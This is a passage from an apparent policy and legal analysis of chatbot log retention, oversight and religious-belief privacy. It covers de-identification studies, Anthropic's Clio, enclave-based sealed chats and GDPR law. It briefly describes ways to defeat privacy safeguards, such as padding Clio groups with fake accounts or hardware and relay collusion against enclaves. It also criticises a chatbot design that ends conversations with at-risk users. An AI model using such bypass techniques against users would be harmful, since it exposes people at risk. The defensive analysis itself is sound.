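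Participants adapted what they shared more often than they stayed silent, and most of their disguises hid who they were but not the problem itself. But Kwesi and colleagues recruited only regular users, so they would have missed anyone whom fear of exposure had kept away altogether. They also relied on participants' accounts without checking any chats. A sample of 21 cannot show how common self-censorship is, and the interviews were about mental health, not faith.

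Participants kept using chatbots, but this does not prove that they accept logging. Those who believed that HIPAA protected them were relying on protection they did not have, and might say less if they found out.

People tend to exaggerate their privacy concerns when researchers ask about them, so records of what they do are useful. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined traffic to Wikipedia before and after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's leaks about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney compared monthly views, from January 2012 to August 2014, of 48 articles that matched terrorism-related keywords in a Department of Homeland Security document.

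Average monthly views of the terrorism articles fell by roughly 19%, from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million. Penney also fitted a statistical model to separate the sudden change in June 2013 from the longer trend. He left out the article on Hamas because two wars in Gaza had sharply increased its traffic. Without it, views dropped immediately by just under 25%. They had been rising by about 41,000 a month before the leaks, and afterwards they fell by about 26,000 a month. English Wikipedia as a whole lost about 15% of its views in June 2013, so at most ten percentage points of the immediate drop were specific to the terrorism articles.

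Penney had no true control group, since the news could have reached any reader. He instead compared the terrorism articles with others that should not have worried people. Traffic to articles on infrastructure and to the most popular Wikipedia pages did not change significantly. But in one analysis, traffic to articles on domestic security agencies fell by about 19%, which was not statistically significant, compared with 26% for the most sensitive terrorism articles. After a correction for the similarity between consecutive months' traffic, the figures were 7% and 25%. The direction of the effect is fairly convincing, but its size depends on the method.

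Penney reports that an earlier study by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker also found a drop, of about 5%, in Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms after the leaks. Neither study shows who stayed away or why. Both concern government surveillance, and someone may react differently to a company's log of their religious doubts. The effect could be larger, because the subject is more personal, or smaller, because a person in distress may have nowhere else to seek help.

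These studies suggest that self-censorship about belief is likely, but they don't measure it. A better test would show randomly chosen users a plain notice of how long the provider keeps their chats and who may read them, then compare what they ask about religion with what other users ask. The researchers could count topics without keeping the conversations.

### Who has the most to lose

For some users, exposure of their beliefs could mean prison or death. Shaheed reported that in 2020 as many as 21 countries criminalised apostasy (abandoning a religion), and 12 of them allowed the death penalty for it. Other countries restrict conversion or punish blasphemy, which puts atheists, dissenters and religious minorities at particular risk. Qatar reportedly criminalises "doubts" about Islamic teaching. A conversation log could give a prosecutor a dated, first-person account of such doubts, linked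 to the user's name.

A log can harm people even when it is wrong about their beliefs. Shaheed argues that punishing people for their thoughts can violate the right to freedom of thought whether or not the authorities have identified those thoughts correctly. A student who asks a chatbot for the best arguments against Islam may be a believer preparing for a debate. If the chatbot's stored reasoning includes a guess that the student has left the faith, that guess could endanger the student as much as a confession would.

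In countries without such laws, the danger is more likely to come from relatives, employers or a religious community. Someone who leaves a close-knit religious group can lose a marriage, a home or a job. Members of minorities may face discrimination whenever an official learns their religion. The European Court of Human Rights recognised this risk when it noted that Turks had to show their identity cards for school registration, identity checks and military service. Surveillance itself can also harm people who have been persecuted. Shaheed cites a report that survivors of torture or persecution suffered symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress when they learned they were being monitored digitally, even if they lived in a safe country.

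Limiting which employees may open a chat is not enough to protect users whose beliefs put them at risk, because a government may be able to compel the provider to hand it over. Deletion protects them better, since a provider cannot surrender text it no longer has. This protection has to apply to everyone by default, because a provider could single out the people at risk only by recording their religion and where they live, which would create the information they need to hide. It also has to cover the chat history on the user's own device, because for someone hiding a loss of faith from their family, the most likely reader is a relative who picks up an unlocked phone.

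## The case for oversight without reading conversations

Deleting conversations protects people whose beliefs put them at risk, but it also destroys the kind of evidence Michael Lines needed. Supporters of a third view think engineering can ease this conflict. A provider can remove identifying details from conversations, analyse them only in large groups, or run them on hardware it cannot see into. Such hardware protects users the most but allows the least oversight, while removing identifying details protects them the least.

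### What de-identification leaves behind

De-identification takes little effort, and providers already use it for training data. It works well when the sensitive part is a name or an address, but in a conversation about faith it is usually the content. If a provider deletes the Sunday school teacher's name, the record still describes a loss of faith, and the teacher is safe only as long as nobody can work out who wrote it.

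In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested how much a reader could still work out about users from their anonymized conversations. In February 2026 they collected complete ChatGPT histories from paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also answered a survey about themselves. The main analysis covered 1,057 users, each with more than ten messages.

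The researchers first had Llama 3.3, a freely downloadable model from Meta, search all 1.24 million donated messages for personal information. It found some in 34.5% of them. Religion accounted for 2.98% of the flagged messages, or about 12,800, and mental health for 1.42%, or about 6,100. Another 11.6% concerned mood, personality or state of mind.

These shares are rough. The researchers told Llama to assume that whatever users asked about concerned them, so a pupil's homework question about Ramadan could count as a disclosure. Llama also had to choose a single label for each message, so a message about despair after losing one's faith could count towards only one of its two subjects. It labelled a message containing the words "the fear is freezing me" as mood, not mental health.

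Next, the researchers removed every message in which Llama found an explicit statement of the user's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. This would remove "I am Christian" but could leave in a question about how to pray. They then asked Llama to guess each user's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages.

They scored the guesses with weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1. The F1 for women combines precision, the share of users labelled as women who were women, with recall, the share of actual women whom the model labelled correctly. The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a low value for either lowers the score. Precision for women was 0.76 and recall was 0.50, which gives an F1 of about 0.6. The F1 for men was 0.84. Averaging the two in proportion to the 360 women and 697 men gives a weighted F1 of 0.76.

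Such a score means little without a comparison, so the researchers used two baselines. One always gives the most common answer. The other is XGBoost, a standard machine-learning program they trained on word frequencies, writing style and topics.

| Attribute | Most common answer | XGBoost | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |

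Llama clearly beat both baselines on gender and country, and it typically needed only the first 5% of a user's history to get these right. It barely beat XGBoost on age.

The country score is less alarming than it looks. Many Brazilians wrote in Portuguese, which made their country easy to guess. Place names may have helped too. Zaman and Garimella write in their introduction that they removed these names, but in their methods section they describe using name-detecting software only to count disclosures. If the names stayed in, a user who mentioned Lagos would have revealed their country.

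The result for religion needs even more caution because the researchers give no baseline. Llama scored 0.71 when guessing the religion of 212 Indian users from their ChatGPT messages. About 80% of people in India's 2011 census were Hindu, and in a group with that make-up, a program that always answered "Hindu" would also score 0.71. The figure therefore doesn't show that Llama detected anyone's religion from their chats. Llama scored 0.83 from the same people's YouTube searches, which included direct requests for prayers and rituals. People ask chatbots about those too, so a better test might still find that chats strongly indicate religion.

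The study tested only one model, Llama, which is much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Its participants were younger, more technical and more fluent in English than most people in their countries. The researchers did not try to identify anyone, and knowing a user's gender and country only narrows the search. Llama misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men, often because they discussed technical subjects, and it placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. A model that guessed religion from similar stereotypes could assign a real person the wrong religion.

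De-identification is still worth doing, but it cannot justify keeping conversations for years or sharing them freely. Zaman and Garimella recommend restricted access, contracts that forbid profiling and re-identification, and repeated tests of what a model can infer. A de-identified archive therefore needs much the same protection as any other. This already matters outside research. Christakis reports that a US court has ordered OpenAI to give millions of de-identified conversations to its opponents in a lawsuit.

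### Studying conversations in groups

In aggregate analysis, a model reads many conversations and describes what they have in common, and staff see only the descriptions. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) presents Anthropic's system for doing this.

Suppose the Sunday school teacher had written to Claude. A model instructed to leave out private details would first summarise the conversation, perhaps as "user discusses losing their religious faith". Clio would convert that summary into numbers that represent its meaning, group it with similar summaries, and discard any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A model would then write a title and description for each remaining group. A final check would delete any group whose description still contained private information. An analyst might learn that many people discuss religious doubt, without seeing what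 the teacher wrote.

Anthropic's definition of private information includes details that point to a small group, such as a village of 100 people, so the name of a small congregation should be left out too. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Clio produced no groups containing private data. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, it identified the right categories with 94% accuracy. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so price is unlikely to be an obstacle.

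Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy, which Tamkin and colleagues say is difficult to provide for free text. Anthropic tested its own system, and later work has examined such systems more sceptically, including *CanaryBench* (2026), a stress test for private details that leak into group summaries, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which is about extracting such details. According to *CLIOPATRA*, Clio's last check uses a model to grade each summary from 1, for direct identifiers such as names, to 5, for general details only. This check works only if the model detects identifying details. An attacker could also, in theory, get around the minimum group size by opening many accounts and surrounding a real user's conversation with fake ones until the group was large enough to pass.

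A summary can also harm people without identifying any of them. Clio does not analyse conversations by location, but it can compare languages. If a provider reported publicly that speakers of one language often ask how to leave Islam, a hostile government could use that finding against a whole community. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this general risk and call it a violation of group privacy.

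Clio is most useful for finding behaviour that looks harmless in any single conversation. Anthropic used it to find many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, then investigated and removed them as a coordinated operation. Anthropic also used it to discover that its safety classifiers wrongly flagged job-application advice and Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A provider could use the same method to learn whether its self-harm classifier flags ordinary prayers of lament, without anyone reading the prayers.

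However, Anthropic caught the keyword accounts with a less private version of the analysis. For safety investigations, it turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check to find the accounts responsible. It can link the results to those accounts, and a small number of authorised staff may read the flagged conversations. Aggregate analysis can therefore show that a problem exists, but acting against particular users still involves reading some of their chats.

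Clio would also be a poor way to find someone like Lines. Tamkin and colleagues say that it is not useful for rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and that it cannot prove a pattern is absent. Clio also needs conversations that the provider's software can read. The provider could delete those conversations after making the summaries, but Clio does not require this.

### How a sealed chat works

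With an ordinary chatbot, the provider's server has to decrypt a message before the model can answer it. Sealed processing confines that step to an enclave, a protected part of the server whose memory stays encrypted. Neither the server's operating system nor its administrators can read what is inside.

The program inside an enclave could copy every message, so remote attestation lets the user's device check the program before sending anything. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a security paper, describes the procedure. The hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the program, called a measurement, and puts it in a signed document that the device can trace back to the chip maker. The device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. If anyone has changed the program, the two will differ. The document can also include a fresh random number and the enclave's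 encryption key, so that nobody can reuse an old document or pass off another connection as the real one.

On 13 May 2026 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, announced a chatbot mode built this way. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) promised that nobody, including the company, could read an Incognito Chat with its assistant, Meta AI. The mode handles only text, and Meta planned to introduce it on WhatsApp and the Meta AI app over the following months. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, and Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describe the path of a message:

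1. The phone uses an anonymous credential to prove that it is running the real WhatsApp app, without revealing whose phone it is.
2. It connects through a relay that another company, Fastly, operates. The relay can see where the connection comes from but cannot read the message, while Meta receives the encrypted message without the user's internet address.
3. The phone obtains the enclave's signed measurement and compares it with an outside log of approved programs. If they do not match, the phone sends nothing.
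4. The phone encrypts the message with a temporary key that only it and the enclave can use.
5. The enclave decrypts the message, generates an answer, encrypts it and erases the conversation from memory. It writes nothing to disk.

The relay also makes it harder to target one person, because an attacker inside Meta cannot steer a chosen user to a compromised machine.

Unlike in an ordinary temporary chat, the provider never receives readable text, so it has nothing to use for training or advertising, or to hand over to a government. Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. According to *Conditional Recall* (2025), Nvidia's Hopper chips lose at most about 7% of their performance in protected mode.

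### Whom the user still has to trust

Christakis and Swire summarise two outside reviews of Meta's system. The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems, eight of them serious. One could have let the software that manages the server read protected memory. Meta fixed all eight before launch. Another firm, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days reviewing an earlier feature that uses the same technology to summarise WhatsApp messages. It confirmed from the source code that the feature did not retain the messages, but warned that Meta and the relay company could defeat the anonymity if they worked together.

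Meta acknowledges that researchers have repeatedly broken the protections of such hardware, and that someone with physical access to a server might also do so. Users also have to trust the chip makers and Meta's own WhatsApp app, which performs the check. Meta promised to publish the checking code and copies of the programs that run in the enclave. Few users will examine them, but a single researcher who finds a discrepancy can warn everyone else. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) still listed questions that needed verification.

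Even an imperfect enclave protects users better than a privacy policy does. A company can change its policy and apply the new terms to conversations it already holds, but it cannot recover text that an enclave has erased. It can still withdraw the protection from future conversations. Less than a week before announcing Incognito Chat, Meta ended optional end-to-end encryption for Instagram direct messages, saying that few people had used it.

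### Whether a provider that cannot see can still step in

The main objection to sealed chats, as Christakis puts it, is that a provider cannot step in to prevent harm if it cannot see the conversation. That is true if stepping in means having an employee read the chat and alert someone, but the model can still read the message inside the enclave and change its reply. If the Sunday school teacher writes about no longer seeing the point of anything, the chatbot can immediately ask what that means and suggest a crisis line. A human reviewer might not see the message for hours.

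WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, told reporters that when users raise harmful topics, the chatbot will steer them towards helpful information if it can, then refuse to answer, and eventually stop interacting (Chan, 2026, *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats*). This makes sense for someone who keeps asking how to build a bomb, but ending the conversation could be dangerous for a suicidal person who has nobody else to talk to.

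Christakis and Swire point out that developers generally train models to direct people who mention suicide to support, not to refuse them. They also describe separate safety classifiers that run inside the enclave and can block a reply. Their source for these classifiers is a Meta post about Llama 3, but Incognito Chats are answered by Muse Spark, a newer model, so it is unclear which checks protect users now. Running a classifier inside an enclave also does not make it more accurate. It can still miss an ambiguous remark, a danger hidden in role-play, or an exchange that becomes harmful over many messages.

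A sealed service could also contact someone without letting the provider read the chat. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, which Dawan Africa's *Meta launches new chat feature for WhatsApp* describes as an optional ChatGPT feature for adults. The user names a friend, relative or carer, and OpenAI notifies that person if its system detects that the user may have discussed self-harm. An enclave could in principle trigger the same kind of alert from the user's phone. This would help only people who had named someone in advance, and a person hiding a loss of faith from their family would need to choose that contact carefully.

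Incognito Chat keeps no memory between sessions, so slow changes are harder to catch. It could not have connected Lines's first question about the "son of man" with his later claim to the title. But the lack of memory would also have kept it from building the stored profile that his lawyers complain about.

### Christakis's compromise

In March 2026, two months before Meta's announcement, Christakis proposed a less absolute design called Sealed Mode. It would be a clearly labelled part of a chatbot for especially sensitive conversations, starting with health. It would keep those conversations out of training, advertising and routine human review, but would allow a reviewer to step in after a serious automated warning. Christakis does not specify the exact technology but suggests encryption and enclaves where feasible.

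| Feature | WhatsApp's Incognito Chat | Christakis's Sealed Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Only if the user reports a chat | Only in exceptional cases, under set criteria and with an access log |
| Memory | None between sessions | A separate health profile, if the user agrees |
| Storage by the provider | None | A short period for security and abuse prevention |
| Subjects | Any, within the safety rules | Health and wellbeing in the main example |

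Sealed Mode would give someone in immediate danger a better chance of human help. But the system would need a way for a reviewer to open a chat in an emergency, and an attacker or a court might try to use the same method. The user would again depend partly on the provider following its own rules.

Separating conversations by subject is also awkward for belief, since a section called "Faith — Sealed" would be another religion box. Christakis suggests that the health version should redirect requests on other subjects, so it might turn the Sunday school teacher away or answer only half the message. A sealed mode that accepts any subject is better for conversations about belief.

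### What a sealed chat costs

The largest loss is the ability to investigate afterwards. A cybersecurity expert told the BBC, in a report carried by MyJoyOnline, that WhatsApp might escape accountability when things go wrong because it would have no chat history. If Lines had used such a mode, his lawyers could not have quoted the messages his case depends on. Users can send an Incognito Chat to Meta for review by reporting it, but people who believe what a chatbot tells them have little reason to do so.

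This loss may benefit the provider. Christakis and Swire observe that many lawsuits against chatbot companies depend on what the company knew, so a company that cannot read conversations faces less legal risk. Families could still argue that the company should have known its product was dangerous. They would have to rely on how it designed and tested the model, since they could not show how the company responded to a warning.

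Sealed chats also hide patterns across accounts. Anthropic found the coordinated keyword accounts by comparing their conversations and tracing the accounts to their owners. Meta's anonymous credentials and relay prevent such tracing. Meta also cannot read a sample of real chats to learn how often its safety checks miss a suicidal user or mistake a prayer for a crisis.

Some of this information could leave the enclave without the conversations. Meta already lets limited reliability logs out. An enclave could also count how often it showed a crisis line and release only the total, the kind of figure California will require from 2027. A regulator could not check the total against the conversations, but it could inspect the counting program and use attestation to confirm that the provider ran it.

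Regulators could also test the model directly. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a way to run safety tests inside an enclave and produce signed proof of which model gave each answer. A regulator could write conversations in which a user gradually develops a religious delusion, then check that users receive the same model that passed. In the paper, running three sets of safety tests on ordinary processors cost 21.7 times as much as running them on graphics chips and took about 100 times as long. Newer protected graphics chips should reduce both the cost and the time. Such tests can still find only the failures that somebody thought to look for.

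Finding patterns over time would require the enclave to keep data between sessions. It could store encrypted notes from earlier sessions, or compare many users' chats as Clio does and release only results about large groups. Either would mean giving up the promise that nothing survives the session. Whoever controls the server might also restore an older copy of the stored data, a problem that *The Proxy Knows Too Much* raises for any enclave that saves its state. Without a defence against this, a note about someone's lost faith could reappear after they had deleted it.

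## What data protection law requires when a chat reveals religion or health

A provider needs a legal justification to store conversations, and the GDPR requires a stronger one when they reveal religion or health. Suppose a user in Germany writes to a chatbot: "I have stopped praying since my diagnosis. Please don't let my family find out." The EU's highest court has not yet ruled on chatbot logs, so whether the provider may keep this message for safety oversight depends on rulings about other services, including a search engine, a social network and an online pharmacy.

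### Whether the message is special category data

Article 9(1) of the GDPR prohibits processing special category data, which includes data revealing religious or philosophical beliefs and data concerning health. Processing means almost anything a company does with data, including collecting and storing it. Article 9(2) lists ten exceptions.

The message implies that the user is ill, used to pray, and has a family who would mind, though it names no illness or religion. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in August 2022 that such implications count as sensitive data. Case C-184/20 concerned a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online, and they named the person's partner, which could reveal the person's sexual orientation. The court held that publishing them amounted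 to processing sensitive data, as the law firm Wiggin reports. Crowell & Moring's *Processing of personal data that may indirectly reveal sensitive information* explains that data can qualify if someone could deduce the sensitive fact from it or find it by cross-referencing.

Data can qualify for special protection even when the inference about a person's religion or health is uncertain. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), decided in October 2024, a German pharmacist sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon, and a competitor sued him for handling health data without the customers' explicit consent. The CJEU classed the customers' names, addresses and order details as health data even though some might have been buying for somebody else, because a probable link between a buyer and a medicine was enough.

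The inference does not have to be correct either. *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21; CJEU, 2023) concerned Facebook's practice of collecting data about users' visits to other websites and linking them to their accounts. The CJEU held that the ban in Article 9(1) applies whether or not the revealed information is true, and whatever the company's aim. If the user were a novelist trying out a line of dialogue, the stored message could still suggest an illness and a lost faith, so the ban might still apply.

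The ruling also covers information about people other than the user. A family that would be upset to hear that someone has stopped praying is probably religious, so the message may also reveal the beliefs of relatives, who never agreed to the chatbot's terms.

The CJEU held in *Meta* that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them during collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. A chatbot provider collects conversations in this way, so one message about prayer can bring the ban to a user's other chats, even if most of them are about recipes and spreadsheets. The provider could separate the message later, but only if a person or program searched the chats for religious content.

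### Why a lawful basis is not enough

Every use of personal data needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6, such as consent, a contract, a legal duty or the company's legitimate interests. For safety logging, a provider would probably choose legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, says in *Guidelines 03/2026* (2026), a draft about scraping websites to train generative AI, that a company relying on this basis must pursue a legitimate interest, need the data for it, and show that the user's interests and rights do not outweigh it.

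Preventing suicide is clearly a legitimate interest, but a company will find it harder to show that it needs the data. In C-184/20 the CJEU held that an intrusion is necessary only if no milder measure could reasonably work as well. The Lithuanian ethics commission had argued that it lacked the staff to check every declaration itself, but the court did not accept this as a reason for publishing people's data. The court was discussing public authorities, but a chatbot company would also struggle to argue that it must store everything because it has too few reviewers to deal with alerts promptly.

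When a company weighs its interests against the user's, the EDPB expects it to give more weight to more sensitive data. The board also recognises that large-scale data collection can lead people to censor themselves.

A provider that meets all these requirements has satisfied only Article 6. It also needs an exception under Article 9(2), and legitimate interests is not one. That basis lets a company weigh its own needs against the user's, a decision Article 9 does not leave to the company. A contract is not an exception either, so the provider cannot rely on the user's acceptance of the terms of service.

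### Testing the exceptions against safety logging

Typing a message is not explicit consent to its storage. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, told a business that wanted to draft replies to clients with ChatGPT that explicit consent requires a clear statement specifying the kind of sensitive data. The business must ask for this consent separately from any other. Updating a privacy policy is not enough, and clients who refuse must still be able to use the service. The EU's rules are almost the same.

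Consent works better for optional features, such as letting the chatbot remember a diagnosis, than for letting staff keep and read chats about health or religion to investigate danger. A safety system that depends on consent does not cover users who decline, and users can withdraw their consent at any time, even during a crisis. Someone in a manic episode like Michael Lines's might withdraw it because of the illness. Users also cannot consent on behalf of their families.

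The vital interests exception allows a company to process sensitive data to protect someone's life, but only if the person the data concern is physically or legally incapable of consenting. It could allow a reviewer to read the chat of someone who has stopped replying after an overdose. It probably does not cover a lucid adult who talks about suicide, and it cannot justify storing the chats of millions of people who are in no danger.

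Non-profit bodies with a religious, philosophical, political or trade union aim may process data about their members, former members and regular contacts, but may not disclose it outside the body without consent. OpenAI and Google would not qualify, but a church with its own chatbot for parishioners might, as long as the chatbot's supplier could not use the chats for its own purposes.

**Data the user has made public.** Under the *Meta* ruling, people make information public only if they clearly choose to make it available to an unlimited number of people. This user asked for secrecy. Sending one friend a link to a shared chat would probably not count as making it public either.

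**Legal claims.** A company may process sensitive data when necessary to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. This exception supports a legal hold after a user like Lines complains, but gives little support for storing everyone's chats. A conversation flagged for suicidal planning is a harder case because, unlike the message about prayer, it gives the company reason to expect a claim. The company could reasonably argue for keeping that conversation until the time limit for suing has passed.

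The exception for substantial public interest comes closest to the purpose of safety oversight, but a company can rely on it only if an EU or national law provides for the processing, keeps it proportionate and includes specific safeguards.

When organisations cannot reasonably obtain consent, the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 allows them to process sensitive data without it to protect children from harm, as well as adults whose care needs leave them unable to protect themselves. A provider might rely on this provision to keep a flagged chat with a suicidal teenager, but could hardly use it to keep an account of losing faith from an adult without such needs. The EU's AI Act requires some record-keeping but contains no general permission to store sensitive conversations for safety. If European legislators want providers to keep these conversations, the clearest solution is a law that states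 the purpose, sets a retention period and limits who may read them.

A company may process health data for diagnosis or treatment, but only under the responsibility of a professional who has a legal duty of secrecy. A hospital's chatbot could meet this condition. Safety reviewers for a general chatbot do not treat anyone, and a confidentiality clause in their employment contracts does not make them health professionals.

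The other three exceptions concern employment and social security, public health, and archives or research. None of the ten lets a provider routinely store every conversation for safety.

### Sensitive data that a company did not ask for

Taken literally, these rules would be hard for many online services to follow. Email companies, for example, store messages about illness and prayer, usually without asking for explicit consent. A chatbot would need an exception even to answer this user, because generating a reply involves processing the message. Some lawyers therefore argue that Article 9 should cover a general service only when its provider intends to use the sensitive content.

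Their best authority is *GC and Others* (C-136/17), a 2019 CJEU ruling. Four people wanted Google to remove search results about them, one of which identified a person as a public relations officer of the Church of Scientology. A search engine could not function if it needed consent before indexing any page that mentioned somebody's religion. As the EDPB explains, the court did not exempt search engines from the ban on processing sensitive data, but applied it only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, a search engine has to check a result when the person it concerns asks.

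In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne applied this reasoning to AI. In urgent proceedings, it refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, partly because it thought the ban on processing other people's sensitive data in such posts takes effect only once those people ask for the data to be removed.

The EDPB is more cautious. Its draft guidelines suggest that the search engine ruling may also help companies that accidentally collect sensitive data while scraping public websites to train AI, if they meet four conditions. Law firms interpret the draft differently. According to Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web*, accidental processing may be lawful even without an Article 9 exception. Alston & Bird's *EU regulators outline GDPR requirements for AI web scraping* says the draft requires an exception even for accidental processing, but accepts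 that the ruling may sometimes provide a justification.

The draft does not cover data that a company already holds, such as its own chat logs, so the conditions apply to such data only by analogy. The table applies the conditions in this way to the stored message and to a self-harm score that a safety check might attach to it.

| Condition in the EDPB draft | The stored message | A self-harm score |
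|---|---|---|
| The activity resembles a search engine's | Hardly: the user wrote to the company in private, while a search engine indexes published pages | No: the company creates new information about the user |
| The company processes sensitive data only by accident | Arguable: it did not ask for the information, but it knows that people confide such things | No: the check looks for signs of mental distress |
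| The company can hardly tell in advance whether the data are sensitive | Yes, until the model interprets the message | No: every score concerns mental health |
| The company takes measures to stop the data spreading | Possible, with limited access and early deletion | Possible, in the same way |

The lenient reading therefore helps least with the records that safety teams want most. A provider that only stores a message can say it has no interest in its content. But once its software searches chats for suicidal thoughts, the provider is deliberately processing health data and needs an exception. This is awkward because a provider that never checks for danger would be in an easier legal position.

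The *Meta* ruling also counts against the lenient reading, because the court said that a company's aim does not matter. Defenders of that reading can reply that Facebook was actively tracking people across other websites, while a chatbot receives whatever users choose to type, and that the CJEU did not overrule *GC and Others*. Barczentewicz wrote in *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case Part 2* that sensitive data remained a difficult problem for digital services and that the court had given little new guidance. The strict reading fits the rulings better for stored conversations, but taken to its limit, it would prevent a chatbot from answering at all without a consent form.

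In its advice on ChatGPT, the ICO accepts that a business cannot always have an Article 9 exception ready when somebody volunteers sensitive information. The business should then review as soon as possible whether it needs the data, delete the data if it does not, and otherwise find a suitable exception. The same may apply to sensitive facts that can only be inferred. Under that approach, a provider could answer the message about prayer and check it for danger, but would need a specific reason to keep it afterwards.

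### Retention periods and users' rights

The GDPR's storage limitation rule, in Article 5, forbids companies from keeping data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. Each purpose therefore needs its own retention period, and the GDPR sets no maximum. Anthropic, for example, could check its classifiers with monthly totals, so checking them hardly justifies, on its own, keeping safety scores linked to individual accounts for seven years.

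Article 17 lets users demand erasure if the company no longer needs the data, or if the company relied on the user's consent and the user withdraws it. The company may refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim or has a legal duty to keep them. Sometimes the provider has disconnected its copy from the user's account, as with Gemini chats that reviewers have seen. Under Article 11, a company that cannot tell whose data it holds does not have to find out, but the user can supply details that identify the record. The date and exact wording of the message about prayer might be enough.

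Users can also demand a copy of their data under Article 15. This right covers conclusions that a company has recorded about them, so it should include safety labels and notes as well as the conversation. In *FT v DW* (C-307/22, 2023), a German patient wanted dental records to sue the dentist. The CJEU held that the first copy must be free and that the patient did not have to give a reason. A European user in Lines's position could therefore obtain the log before deciding whether to sue.

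Another 2023 case, *Pankki S* (C-579/21), concerned access logs. An employee of a Finnish bank, who was also a customer, learned that colleagues had looked at his customer data and asked for their names. The court held that people are entitled to know when and why staff consulted their data, but not normally the employees' names, unless they need the names to exercise their rights. By the same reasoning, chatbot users in the EU could demand to know when and why anyone opened their conversations. Christakis found that consumers typically cannot find this out.

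The right of access also creates a risk for this user, because a relative could impersonate them and request the chats. The GDPR lets a company ask for proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts about who is making the request. For chats like these, a provider should do more than check that the request came from the user's email address, because a family member might have access to that account.

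The GDPR requires a company to carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing special category data on a large scale. The company must describe the planned processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out how it will reduce them. If a high risk remains, it must consult the regulator before starting. A company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users could hardly avoid this duty. But companies do not have to publish their assessments, so users normally cannot check whether a provider has considered people who hide a loss of faith from their families.

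### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon change some of these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Its changes to the AI Act became law in July 2026, but its changes to the GDPR are still a proposal. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The Council and Parliament must then agree on a text, so the details could still change.

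The member states want a new Article 88bis stating that companies may develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement from the privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls this "digital expropriation" and argues that the text would in effect presume that a company's interests outweigh the user's, even for chats written years ago. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news site's summary, reports that companies would still have to weigh those interests and let people object. Either way, Article 88bis would supply only a lawful basis under Article 6, and a provider would still need an exception for the message about prayer.

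The package contains a narrow exception of this kind. A note by the presidency of the Council of the EU explains that the Commission proposed to allow sensitive data to remain in an AI system if the company did not aim to process them. KIberblick reports that under the member states' version, such data may be in training material only incidentally. A company that finds them must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

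Supporters see a practical need for this exception. Large collections of text nearly always contain some sensitive data, and Jameson points out in *Mind the gap* that no existing exception fits model development neatly. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, recommended adopting the exception along with the article on legitimate interests.

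The new exception would probably be useless for safety logs. A self-harm check looks for health data on purpose, so it would not qualify. The duty to delete would also hinder safety teams, because they most want to keep the conversations in which they have found signs of illness.

Other changes in the member states' text would affect people who confide in chatbots:

- Data without names or other direct identifiers would no longer count as personal data in the hands of a third party that cannot identify the people concerned. Contractors who review chats on a provider's behalf would still have to follow the GDPR, but an independent recipient might not. Zaman and Garimella's findings suggest that such a recipient could still learn a lot from the chats.
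- Companies could more easily refuse requests for access that they consider unfounded or excessive. Someone gathering evidence for a lawsuit might find it harder to get their log.
- Companies would have to report a data breach to the regulator only if it was likely to pose a high risk to people, and within 96 hours instead of 72. A leak of identifiable chats about illness or faith should still meet that threshold.

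### What regulators have decided about chatbots

In April 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined the American company Luka €5 million over Replika, a companion chatbot it had promoted as a way to improve users' mood. The Garante found that Luka had not identified a lawful basis for its processing, had given users inadequate information, and had no working age check although it claimed to exclude minors. Because these failures were so basic, the authority could fine Luka without deciding how Article 9 applies to intimate conversations. The Garante opened a separate investigation into how the company trained its model.

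The Garante had also blocked DeepSeek in January 2025, after judging that the Chinese company had not adequately explained which data it collected and where it stored them. Neither decision set a retention period for conversations.

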